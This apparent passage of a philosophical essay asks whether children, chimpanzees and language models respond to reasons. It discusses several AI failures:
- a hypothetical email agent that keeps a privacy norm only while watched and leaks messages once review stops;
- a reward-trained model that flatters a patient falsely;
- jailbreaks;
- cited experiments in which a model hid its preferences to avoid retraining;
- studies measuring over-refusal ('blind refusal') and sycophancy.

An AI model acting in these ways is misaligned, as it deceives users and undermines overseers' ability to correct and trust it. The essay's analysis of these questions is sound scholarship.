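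In a second study, every child learned the game and Max always built with the blocks, but he first said either that he would dax or that he would build instead. Another 24 three-year-olds protested far more often when he had said he would dax, again in normative language. Twenty-four two-year-olds, playing a simpler version, also protested more in that case, but only with commands. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, marked the difference by location, so that the same act was a mistake in one place and acceptable in another.

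Children even seem to find norms where nobody has taught them any. Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something once, with no sign that it was the proper way, protested when a puppet did it differently. This fits badly with the idea that a trainer instils norms through patient reward and correction, and better with Nozick's suggestion that we are born disposed to attach "oughts" to things. But by the age of three, these children had already had years of correction from their parents.

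Other researchers doubt how much protest reveals. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) examined what the method can and cannot tell us about early normative understanding. One worry is that a child might object because Max said he would dax and then did something else. This would explain the second study, but it explains less easily why three-year-olds say that the game does not go like that. Brinck (2014) raised a different objection in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*. The rules of daxing define the game, as the rules of chess define chess, whereas the norms of ordinary social life regulate things that people would do anyway, such as eating together. Brinck concluded that the puppet studies provide limited evidence about social norms. In her view, children begin to learn social norms in their first year, as a practical skill that depends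 on taking part in activities with others.

The studies are good evidence that three-year-olds enforce a norm they take to apply to everyone who plays, and weaker evidence for two-year-olds. They don't show that the children grasp reasons as reasons, because a child can know how daxing goes without seeing any point in playing it that way, like Broome's man with the tie. They also don't show that the children can govern themselves by norms, since correcting a puppet is easier than correcting oneself. In a 2013 study by Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris, children between three and eight said they should share stickers equally with another child, but the younger ones kept more for themselves, and only those of about seven or eight shared equally.

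### Chimpanzees and the stone in the box

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence. They worked at a sanctuary in Uganda with groups of 15 to 23 animals, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025). An experimenter hid food in one of several containers, gave the chimpanzee a clue and let it choose, then gave it another clue and let it choose again. The animals treated seeing food as stronger evidence than hearing it rattle, and a rattle as stronger than traces of food (Smithsonian magazine, *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*).

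*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract with figures for 15 animals, reports that in the first two experiments the chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong clue did. If the order of the clues had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than once in a thousand times in each experiment. An animal that followed the latest clue would have switched equally often whichever clue came first.

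That could still mean that the stronger clue attracts the animals more. The later experiments, which Krywko (2025) describes in *The evolution of rationality*, were designed to look for more:

- **A removed option.** With three containers, the chimpanzee heard a rattle from one and saw food in another, and got no clue about the third. When the experimenter took away the container with the visible food, the animal chose the one that had rattled. It had apparently kept the weaker clue in mind.
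- **A repeated clue.** Hearing the same rattle again did not make the animals more likely to choose that container. A new kind of clue did, such as the sound of a second piece of food dropping in, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.
- **A defeated clue.** The chimpanzee chose a container that rattled over one with a trail of peanuts leading to it. The experimenter then took a stone out of the first container, and the animals tended to switch.

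The stone works like Leo's remark about the lights. Philosophers call it an undermining defeater, because it takes away the support for a belief without supporting the opposite. Seeing that the container was empty would be an overriding defeater, which does support the opposite. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports testing 22 chimpanzees with undermining defeaters. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed that it was a picture of an apple. In a control for the sound version, the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have made the rattle. The animals switched significantly more often when the evidence was undermined, and the effect was about the same size for sights and sounds.

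Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence explicitly and weigh it reflectively. Blakey and colleagues separately give the argument for reading such results this way. To respond to an undermining defeater, a creature has to identify something as its evidence and then judge that evidence to be misleading, which would be a basic grasp of a reason as a reason.

But a creature could also switch by estimating where the food is, without thinking about evidence. Suppose that food and stones always rattle, and that one container in ten has a stone in it, whether or not it also has food. Suppose also that a trail of peanuts is twice as likely to lead to the container with the food as to the other. With these invented numbers, Bayes' theorem gives the following probabilities.

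| What the chimpanzee has observed | Chance that the food is in container 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A rattle from container 1 | 91% |
| Then a trail leading to container 2 | 83% |
| Then a stone from container 1 | 33% |

The stone accounts for the noise, so the noise no longer favours container 1, and the trail now determines which container is more likely to hold the food. The calculation is only about food, stones, trails and noises. The same approach explains why a repeated rattle adds no further evidence, since whatever caused the first would also cause the second. A chimpanzee that made such estimates would be doing something impressive and much more flexible than following a habit, but it could do so without asking whether the rattle was a good reason.

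Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved, agreed that the animals have a complex awareness but took no position on what they reflect on. According to the article, they may think mainly in pictures. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) provides some independent support for Engelmann. After choosing one of two cups, chimpanzees could exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward, and they did so more often when they had not seen where the food went. This suggests they are sensitive to how sure they are, though being unsure is different from thinking about one's reasons.

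A harder test is whether a child or animal can work out for itself that a source is unreliable. Blakey and colleagues tried this with 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen with a reward behind it, while another was right only half the time. Both people then used new ways of indicating a screen, so subjects had to distrust the person rather than a particular gesture. None of the groups followed the unreliable person less than the reliable one. When the two competed directly, the subjects chose the reliable person in almost exactly half the trials.

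This does not show that two-year-olds cannot respond to undermining defeaters. All three groups followed both people less as the experiment went on, so they may have come to distrust both or become confused. They also saw only eight misleading trials. In a later study, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, adults did make the distinction, but their responses depended on how strong the counterevidence was. In an earlier study by Schleihauf, four- and five-year-olds changed their minds more often when someone told them that their reason for a belief was bad. That is closer to what Leo does to Rosa, and it involves speech.

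The experiments therefore show that chimpanzees are sensitive to evidence, including evidence that bears on other evidence. They make it more plausible that chimpanzees grasp reasons as reasons, but the estimate about food and stones would lead to the same choices without such a grasp. Experiments on belief revision do not test whether animals enforce norms. In a 2012 study by Katrin Riedl and colleagues, chimpanzees punished a thief who took their own food but not one who took another chimpanzee's, whereas three-year-olds object to a puppet's mistake even when it does not affect them.

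### Who trained the first trainers

If every child needs trainers who know the rules, somebody must have come to know them without being trained. To explain how, Philip Kitcher suggests that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not enough to keep quarrels from breaking those groups up. Once they had language, they could talk about what had gone wrong and agree on rules. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) dates this to at least fifty thousand years ago. Critics pointed out that cooperation can evolve without agreed rules. Kitcher accepts that, but answers that he wants to explain how people came to reflect on their behaviour and apply rules to it, which is different from behaving nicely.

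Michael Baurmann asked how people without norms could have held such a discussion and reached a collective decision. Kitcher concedes that his story is probably too simple. He also allows that the first rules and the early stages of language may have developed together, in which case neither had to be complete before the other could begin.

Natural selection may have favoured the capacity for normative guidance itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes this as the most common view, but also sets out an alternative on which the capacity is a by-product of general intelligence. If so, Nozick would be wrong to posit a special module, and a creature clever enough in other ways might learn to follow norms if it grew up among people who had them.

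### What language and community are needed for

Sensitivity to evidence requires neither language nor a community. The chimpanzees revised their choices without words, and nobody had to teach Okrent's rat that pressing an empty lever was incorrect. But other animals can be a source of evidence. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes a further experiment in which chimpanzees gave up their own choice more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did. The result was only just statistically significant.

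Enforcing a shared norm requires a community, but it is less clear that it requires language. Two-year-olds protested without normative words, and an adult could use gestures to show a child the right way to play. But all the children in these studies had grown up surrounded by speech, so we cannot tell from their protests whether a child without any language would object. Rules that people discuss and change, like those of the ancestors Kitcher describes, do require language.

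Whether grasping a reason as a reason requires language depends on what such grasping involves. If it means being able to say why one believes something and to answer objections, it requires language by definition. If it means treating evidence as something that can turn out to be misleading, language may not be necessary, and the chimpanzee that abandons the rattling container is the best candidate so far. The strongest argument that a community is also required comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who influenced Brandom. He argued that if whatever seems right to a person is right, there is no such thing as being right. Other people can correct her mistakes, but she can also discover a mistake about where the food is by finding a container empty. Other people seem indispensable only for standards that cannot be checked against the physical world alone, such as how to use the word "red" or how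 to play at daxing.

Even where conversation isn't necessary, it makes people better at responding to reasons. Schleihauf told Scientific American that humans are special because "We give and ask for reasons." A chimpanzee discovers that its evidence was misleading if someone happens to take out the stone, but Leo can tell Rosa that hers was misleading, because he knows something about the shop that she could not have seen from across the street.

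## Could an artificial system respond to reasons at all?

A language model can take Rosa's part in the conversation about the shop. If someone asks how it knows the shop is open, it can cite the lights, and if someone objects that the owner leaves them on all night, it can withdraw the claim. No chimpanzee can do this. But several philosophers argue that such a system does not respond to reasons, and that making it more capable would not help. They argue that it has no beliefs or aims, that it treats every norm as a penalty, that it has no standing among those who give and ask for reasons, or that it feels nothing and has nothing to lose.

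### No beliefs or aims

A dictionary contains a great deal of information, but nothing is a reason for a dictionary to believe anything. The simplest argument against artificial systems treats language models in the same way:

1. Reasons count for or against what an agent believes, intends or does, so only something with beliefs or aims can respond to them.
2. A language model has no beliefs or aims.
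3. So a language model cannot respond to reasons.

Hofweber and colleagues defend part of the second premise for some models and reject it for others. The fact that a model reliably names Paris as the capital of France does not show that it knows or believes this. A hiker can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow has no knowledge. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs.

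A belief is defective if it is false. In a model that developers train only to predict text, an internal state succeeds if it improves the predictions, whether or not it is true. Suppose most of the training text repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. A state that represents the myth as true would help the model predict that text, so it would not be defective by the standard of the model's training. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail.

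Further training can change the standard. If raters reward true answers, training selects internal states partly because they lead to true answers, so a false state is then defective. The same might hold for a model with a camera, or for one whose developers chose its training text because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that raters reward only what they take to be true, but point out that philosophers have a similar problem in explaining how perception connects people to the truth and not just to appearances.

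Their account makes belief depend on how a system came about. It seems to imply that Swampman, a duplicate of a person formed by chance, has no beliefs, though he would say and do whatever the original person would. Functionalists avoid this result because they define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of and however it arose. Sekatskaya (2026) applies functionalism to language models in *Against Coercion*, an unreviewed preprint. On this view, a state inside a network is a belief if it has the same causes and effects as a belief. She argues that critics who reply that the network only predicts text confuse the training objective with the mechanism that training produced.

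Whether a model has beliefs and whether those beliefs ought to be coherent are separate questions. The texts that models learn from contradict one another, so a model that only had to predict them would predict them less accurately if it were consistent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that people ought to be consistent because they aim to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A model trained to be truthful is subject to the same norm, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

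They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim p. One asks the model whether p is the case, and adds up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, as(p), and to all the ways of saying no, ds(p). Its degree of belief is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model, when asked whether the shop is open, has a 60% probability of saying yes, 15% of saying no, and 25% of changing the subject. Its degree of belief that the shop is open is the share of yes among its yes and no answers, which is 60/75, or 80%. Its degree of belief that the shop is not open should then be 20%. If its answers when asked whether the shop is not open yield 45% instead, it is incoherent, and therefore irrational in a way that a system without beliefs cannot be. This method assumes that the model says what it believes, so it would not work for a model that can lie.

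Coherence alone does not make a system sensitive to reasons, and Hofweber and colleagues set aside the norms for responding to evidence. But if they are right that some models have beliefs, evidence can count for or against those beliefs.

It is less clear that models have aims. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a preprint by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, argues that language models have internal representations of the world, but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires and intentions require. Any aims a model has could be its own even if they came from its developers, just as a girl's love of football can be her own even if she got it entirely from her father. And a system without desires could still respond to reasons for belief. A weather-forecasting system could change its forecasts because of new evidence, and stop relying on a station when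 it learned that the station's thermometer was broken, without wanting anything.

### Norms as costs

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system that works by optimisation can be governed by norms. Her paper, also an unreviewed preprint, is mainly about language models trained on human feedback. The argument runs as follows:

1. A norm governs a system only if the system treats some ways of breaking it as forbidden, not just as costly.
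2. The system must also be able to stop when it is about to break the norm, even if going on has the highest expected value.
3. Training on human feedback combines everything that people value in an answer, such as accuracy and politeness, into a single number.
4. On a single scale, a large enough gain in one value outweighs a loss in any other, so nothing is forbidden.
5. A system that always picks the highest-scoring output cannot stop because it has reached a boundary, since stopping is only another option with a score.
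6. So norms cannot govern such a system.

Suppose a model's reward includes 100 points for an accurate answer, plus points for pleasing the user. A patient asks whether his new diet cured his infection, which it did not. The true answer pleases him a little, which adds 10 points, for a total of 110. The false answer gets points only for pleasing him. If it gets 60, the model tells the truth, but if it gets 111, the model tells him what he wants to hear. If accuracy were worth 1,000 points, the model would still give the false answer whenever that answer scored more than 1,010.

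Sarma supports the second step by comparing an autopilot with a pilot. When the instruments contradict one another, the autopilot keeps calculating a course from meaningless data, whereas the pilot is alarmed and stops relying on them. She argues that this alarm cannot itself be reasoning, because the reasoning may be what has gone wrong. A monitor that reasoned would need a second monitor to check it, and so on. The alarm must work more like the pain that makes someone pull her hand off a hot stove.

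The first step is plausible for a few norms, such as the one against killing for money, but doubtful as a condition for responding to reasons in general, because most reasons can be outweighed. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise if she has to take an injured stranger to hospital. She gives up one consideration for another, and a person who refused to do so would be less sensitive to reasons. The flattering model goes wrong because it gives up accuracy to please the patient, and his pleasure has no bearing on whether the diet cured him.

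Even where a norm should be absolute, the argument draws a conclusion about how a system works from its third step, which is about how developers train it. In ordinary use, a language model uses its trained weights to calculate probabilities for the next token, and does not usually calculate the reward for each possible answer. Similarly, a pupil could learn long division from a teacher who gives a single mark for arithmetic and neatness combined, and afterwards she would divide without working out what mark each digit would earn. A network might likewise learn from a single score to refuse every request for a patient's records, whatever the gain from complying.

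Sarma denies that this would be enough. She thinks a trained refusal is still only a weighted part of the reward, and cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks do show that many trained refusals give way under pressure. But people's scruples also give way, and Sarma says that when this happens, people have failed to use a capacity they still have. To deny that a model has such a capacity, one would have to know how the model works, not just that its training used a score.

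It also matters what counts as maximising. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pointed out, some utility function fits almost any behaviour, so one could also describe the pilot as choosing the option with the highest score. Sarma recognises this in discussing theories on which the brain always minimises prediction error, and replies that the fact that they can redescribe any behaviour shows only that optimisation is a flexible way of describing things. Someone defending a language model could reply the same way.

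If coming from a process with a single score were enough, the argument would rule out evolved creatures too. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants and trades every other trait against that. Sarma answers that selection built mechanisms that now work by their own logic. People do not calculate how many descendants each action will bring them, and the front of the brain can override the pull of a reward. This is a good answer, but it depends on a difference between process and product that also applies to trained networks. She would have to show that a network, unlike a brain, still only maximises.

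Sarma leaves open whether engineers could build an artificial system with an alarm that is not part of the optimisation. She also says that nobody can confirm from outside that any system, including a human being, has such an alarm. If she is right, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the engineers had succeeded.

### Keeping a norm only when someone is watching

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, another unreviewed preprint, draw a weaker conclusion from an argument that is harder to reject. They imagine an agent that handles email under a norm never to disclose private messages. It follows the norm while people are reviewing its traffic, but once they stop, it forwards some private messages to rescue a stalled negotiation.

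1. Reward training changes a system only through behaviour that receives a score.
2. One possible system always keeps the norm. Another keeps it only when it estimates that its behaviour will receive a score.
3. Whenever there is a score, the two behave alike, so they get the same scores and training changes them in the same way.
4. So the scores cannot favour the system that always keeps the norm.

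Suppose the agent gains 5 by forwarding a message and loses 20 if anyone notices. If the chance that someone notices is q, the expected value of forwarding is 5 − 20q.

| Chance that someone notices | Expected value of forwarding | What an agent that treats the norm as a cost does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −15 | Keeps the norm |
| 50% | −5 | Keeps the norm |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 10% | 3 | Breaks the norm |
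| 0% | 5 | Breaks the norm |

An agent that follows the norm unconditionally keeps it in every row. A tester who looked only at cases like the first two rows could not tell the agents apart. If the penalty rose to 100, the other agent would keep the norm until the chance of being noticed fell below 5%, but no penalty would deter it if nobody could notice.

Developers might disguise some tests as ordinary use, but they score those tests too, so an agent that could tell them from real use would pass them and keep breaking the norm elsewhere. A model given a written list of principles might treat it as authoritative, or might have learned only that following it is usually rewarded. The second case can cause harm only if nobody scores some of what the system does and the system can detect this better than by chance. Baum and colleagues think both conditions hold for current systems.

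They do not claim that training must produce the agent that cheats. If training favours simple solutions, it may produce the agent that always complies, because that agent does not have to check whether anyone is watching. But if training tends to reuse abilities a model already has, it may produce the one that cheats, since language models are already good at noticing their circumstances. On this argument, a trained system could still keep a norm for good reasons, but good behaviour under observation cannot prove that it does.

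Parents are in much the same position. When they check, a girl who is honest only when she might be caught looks the same as one who is always honest. Parents can correct only the lies they catch, yet many children grow up to be honest even when no one could catch them lying.

Baum and colleagues discuss one reason why people might differ from models. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to become someone who keeps bargains even when cheating would go unnoticed, but only if others can judge that person's character better than by chance and refuse to deal with cheats. Baum and colleagues reply that training cannot detect a model's disposition, and that a model loses nothing it cares about if its developers replace it. Their reply explains why a model may not benefit from being trustworthy, but it does not show that training could never make one trustworthy,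 since people sometimes become honest for reasons other than their own benefit.

Baum and colleagues also claim that a trained system records only how strongly considerations count, and not which one defeats another or why. This seems too strong. In the chimpanzee experiment, the rattle supported the belief that there was food in the container until the experimenter took out a stone. A network that gave the rattle great weight when no stone was shown, and no weight when one was, would have learned that the stone defeats the rattle. Baum and colleagues could answer that it still would not have learned why. To settle that, we would have to check whether it also discounted a rattle that came from a loose button or a broken lid.

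### No standing to give reasons

Suppose an artificial system had beliefs and could revise them when Leo objected. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also an unreviewed preprint, would still deny that it takes part in giving and asking for reasons. He draws on Brandom's view that a speaker who makes a claim takes on commitments that others can hold her to. Applied to reasons, his argument has three steps:

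1. To give or accept a reason, one must have a place in a practice whose members can challenge one another, impose sanctions and bear the consequences of their claims.
2. When a person and a language model exchange messages, only the person has such a place.
3. A place in a practice is not an ability, so a more capable model would not have one either.

Fenoglio supports the second step with three conditions: only people judge whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for its consequences, and an output counts for something only if people take it up, so even a sensible text has no standing if nobody reads it. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case Sarma describes, illustrates the first two. Lawyers gave a court a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, after ChatGPT had assured them that the cases were real, and the judge fined the lawyers. Sparrow and Flenady similarly conclude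 in *The Testimony Gap* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025) that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if people accept responsibility for them.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (*Philosophy & Technology*), also starts from Brandom but reaches the opposite view. He argues that the great complexity of neural networks does not prevent systems built on them from being rational agents. On his view, a system enters the space of reasons if it can play Brandom's game, in which speakers ask one another for reasons and give them.

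Philosophers can disagree about what playing the game involves. Muhammad points out in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that, for Brandom, a speaker is also bound by how she repairs or withdraws a claim. A model might meet much of Brandom's standard within a conversation. If it withdrew its claim that the shop was open and also stopped advising Rosa to buy milk there, Leo could keep score of its commitments as he does of hers. But if it made the same mistaken claim the next day, he might wonder whether it had ever been committed to anything. Fenoglio would say that it had not, because nobody could hold it to account.

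Fenoglio's argument is persuasive about accountability, but responding to reasons seems to be different from being accountable. When a four-year-old breaks a window, her parents pay for it, but she can learn not to kick her ball near the house because the glass might break. Jim, in *Huckleberry Finn*, lives under laws that give him almost no standing to make claims against white people, yet he responds to reasons as well as anyone in the novel. Fenoglio could answer that the girl and Jim have a place in other practices, among their families and friends. But Jim could still weigh evidence if everyone stopped listening to him.

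Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing in normative practice that they now lack. The law already gives companies a form of standing by letting them make contracts and making them pay damages. He denies only that a system could acquire such standing just by becoming more capable.

### Feelings and something to lose

Some philosophers think that a machine could not act for moral reasons even if it always did the right thing. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued for this in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), a paper about weapons that choose their own targets. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who is never moved by the harm he does but kills only when the rules of war allow it. There seems to be something wrong with sending him to fight, even if he behaves as well as a good soldier.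 They think that an autonomous weapon would be like him:

1. Someone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs either a suitable belief and desire, as Davidson held, or the ability to take a consideration to count in favour of what it does.
3. A machine has neither.
4. So a machine that kills does not do so for the right reasons, however good its decisions are.

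The third premise brings back the dispute over whether machines can have beliefs and aims, and anyone who thinks they can will reject it. Carissa Véliz gave another argument for the premise in "Moral Zombies" (2021), which is that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. On her view, an algorithm that feels nothing could have a list of values with a number next to each, but it could not value anything and so could not act for moral reasons.

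Véliz may be right that one way of understanding pain requires having felt it. But a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can learn that hitting hurts other people and treat this as a reason not to do it. She could reply that they have suffered in other ways, but that wouldn't show that their restraint depends on this experience. Her argument also applies mainly to moral reasons. It is hard to see why a system would need to have felt anything to treat a broken thermometer as a reason to distrust its reading.

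In "The Moral Decision Machine" (2024), Zacharus Gudmunsen argues that an artificial agent could respond to moral reasons as competently as people do. He imagines a machine that does so by deferring to other people's moral judgments. The machine need not be conscious, so if the example works, responding competently to moral reasons does not require consciousness. However, Gudmunsen thinks the machine's dependence on other people's judgments may prevent it from being a responsible moral agent.

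The machine's deference may also weaken his example. A machine that spares a prisoner only because its advisers tell it to is responding to their advice, not to the prisoner's fear. If they told it that left-handed prisoners do not matter, it might shoot those prisoners. People also defer to others, but most can sometimes see for themselves that the advice they are given is wrong. A more convincing example would be a machine that noticed the prisoner's fear and questioned its advisers because of it. Such a machine might be harder to build, but the description does not imply that it must be conscious.

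Others think that an agent can respond to reasons only if it has something at stake. On Okrent's account, an organism does, because it has to keep itself alive. On this view, a language model's mistakes matter to its users and developers but not to the model, so nothing could be a reason for the model.

But an agent can respond to reasons with nothing of its own at stake. People prefer a judge who has nothing to gain or lose from her verdict, because she is more likely to decide on the evidence. A defender of the argument can answer that the judge still cares about justice, and that she could not care about anything if she were not a living creature with needs. That last claim needs support, because even if only living creatures have cared about anything so far, it does not follow that caring depends on hunger or the risk of death.

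Sekatskaya would say that some models do have something at stake. She holds that a system values its own survival if its internal states lead it to do things that require it to continue as it is, even if it feels no fear of being shut down. She thinks that some current models already meet this condition, and cites experiments in which a model concealed its preferences so that its developers would not train them away. Someone who agrees with Okrent will still ask whether it would be bad for such a model not to survive.

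### How weak is weak responsiveness?

Sekatskaya also claims that current models are already weakly responsive to reasons. She uses Fischer and Ravizza's standard, which requires a suitable response to a sufficient reason in only one possible situation. She notes that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims can conflict. For example, a model might have to comment on a user's mediocre novel. No fixed rule determines how much it should criticize, so it has to consider what the user wants and why. She asks why a model that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

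A swindler can be very good at working out what his victims have reason to want without treating any of it as a reason to be honest. A model could likewise predict what would persuade a user even if nothing counted as a reason for the model itself. The novel therefore shows that a model can keep track of reasons, but not that it acts on them as reasons.

Weak responsiveness is also a very low standard. Suppose a program approves every expense claim, however unreasonable, unless the receipt contains the word "bribe". If refusing in that case counts as recognising a reason and acting on it, the program is weakly responsive. So is the shoplifter who would stop only for a teenager reading *Ham on Rye*. Because of cases like his, Fischer and Ravizza required more than weak responsiveness for someone to be responsible.

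Sekatskaya does not treat responding to reasons as enough for full agency either. She calls current models "emergent agents" and reserves genuine agency for future systems that also start actions on their own, remember what they have believed and intended, and keep a stable character. She supports her claim about current models with illustrations and citations of earlier experiments.

Even the low standard requires a system to recognise a reason, not just to behave differently when something changes. A thermostat switches off when the room is warm, but it does not recognise the warmth as a reason to switch off. A critic who thinks a model has no beliefs will say the same of the model, so Sekatskaya's claim depends on her functionalism. If functionalism is right, a single suitable response is enough to meet the low standard. Showing that a model is any more sensitive to reasons than the shoplifter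 would take many more responses, to reasons that differ in kind and strength.

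## Do today's language models respond to reasons?

Fischer and Ravizza could only imagine putting Nina in different situations to see what she would do, but researchers can run this kind of test on a language model. A model's weights normally stay the same between conversations, so researchers can ask it a question, change one detail, and ask the same system again. If the model responds to reasons, its answer should change when a relevant reason changes and stay the same when nothing relevant does. If it explains its answer, the reasons it gives should be the ones that produced the answer.

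These tests measure behaviour, which matters even though it cannot settle whether a model has beliefs. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines an aligned agent, human or artificial, as one that responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. He distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, much as Fischer and Ravizza distinguish receptivity from reactivity. He thinks the best current models are good at recognising reasons in written cases, but his laboratory has done less work on whether models act on those reasons.

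### Rules that do not deserve obedience

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines whether language models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. It reports that when a journalist in an authoritarian country asked how to get round the censors, one model gave useful advice and another refused.

The researchers used 1,290 invented requests for help in breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was just and fairly applied. In the others, something undermined it. For example, the authority had no right to impose it, the rule was absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the requests, and automatic checks removed any non-control case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from the Claude 4.6,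 GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3 families. GPT-5.4 classified the responses without being told which model had written them, and two human reviewers mostly agreed with it about which responses helped the user.

The models helped with 24.6% of requests to break an undermined rule and 4.2% of requests to break a just rule, so the merits of the rule made some difference. But they gave no usable help with the other 75.4% of undermined-rule requests. Pattison and colleagues count all of these responses as refusals, including sympathetic ones that suggest legal channels instead, and call the pattern "blind refusal".

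The models differed greatly. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests to break undermined rules, and the standard model did no better with reasoning switched on. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of requests to break just rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 is more permissive, not more discriminating, but that depends on how one measures discrimination. The gap between Grok 4's two rates is 24.5 percentage points, larger than the average gap of about 20. However, Grok 4 was less than twice as likely to help when the rule was undermined, while the models taken together were almost six times as likely. The researchers thought the Claude and Gemini models did best, though no model often helped break undermined rules while rarely helping break just ones. These figures may not hold for newer models released since.

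There may have been good reasons for some refusals. Advice on disabling a landlord's illegal camera could also help a burglar. Lazar writes that the cases involved no prospect of harm, but an automatic check flagged 57.4% of the undermined-rule cases as requiring information that could be dangerous in itself. The models still refused in 59.6% of the remaining cases, but the rule's merits made much more difference there. The gap between undermined and just rules was 33.3 points, compared with 9.2 points in the flagged cases. So some of the refusals in the flagged cases were probably responses to danger.

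Responses in 57.5% of the undermined-rule cases discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, as did more than half of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues infer that the models can reason about a rule's legitimacy, but that this reasoning often doesn't affect what they do. The 57.5% is probably too high, since the human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too often credited responses with such a discussion. A model can also discuss a rule's legitimacy and reach the wrong conclusion. Still, many of these responses resemble Nina's decision to pay $800 for a ticket while recognising that she shouldn't.

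### Stronger and weaker reasons

Nina's erratic fellow buyer refused to pay $400 for a ticket but agreed to pay $800. Lazar and two colleagues looked for the same fault in language models. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven statements that give steadily stronger reasons for choosing an outcome. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. They asked models to choose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements, repeating every comparison 20 times. A model that is sensitive to the strength of reasons should choose higher rungs more often.

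GLM 4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text, scored 10% on a measure of how consistently the models did this. The best models, which Lazar does not name, scored between 70% and 80%. Yet when the researchers asked models to compare the rungs of a ladder directly, the models put the rungs in the expected order about 97% of the time. So they could usually tell which of two reasons was stronger, but did not always give the stronger one more weight against something else. Lazar suspects that models are most consistent about topics close to those in their later training. He adds that such forced choices are not meant to predict what a model would do in real situations.

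### Evidence and pressure

Suppose a doctor asks a model how likely it is that a patient needs antibiotics. She might then give it a positive swab result, or say only that the hospital's director would like a high estimate. The model may raise its estimate in either case, but only the swab result is a reason to raise it.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate these influences by testing all four combinations of evidence and pressure. With invented numbers, a model's estimates might look like this:

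| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 40% | 55% |
| New evidence | 70% | 80% |

The evidence raises the estimate by 30 points without pressure and by 25 points with it, so its average effect is 27.5 points. The pressure raises the estimate by 15 points without the evidence and by 10 with it, an average of 12.5. Pressure would have no effect on a model that responded only to reasons.

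Guo and Cui compared Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 36 scenarios, and added Gemma 3 12B for some tests on 12 of them. The broad differences between the models could change with the neutral message used for comparison, the method of generating answers, or the required reply format. Some narrower patterns within a single model were stable. Guo and Cui also told models to resist pressure, and in some settings this made them move away from whatever the pressure favoured. If a model becomes less likely to recommend antibiotics because a director wants them, the director's wishes are still affecting its answer.

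*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of influence on four small models, using questions about facts, common misconceptions and arithmetic. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a note with relevant evidence. The researchers also presented the same note as the user's own opinion.

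| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

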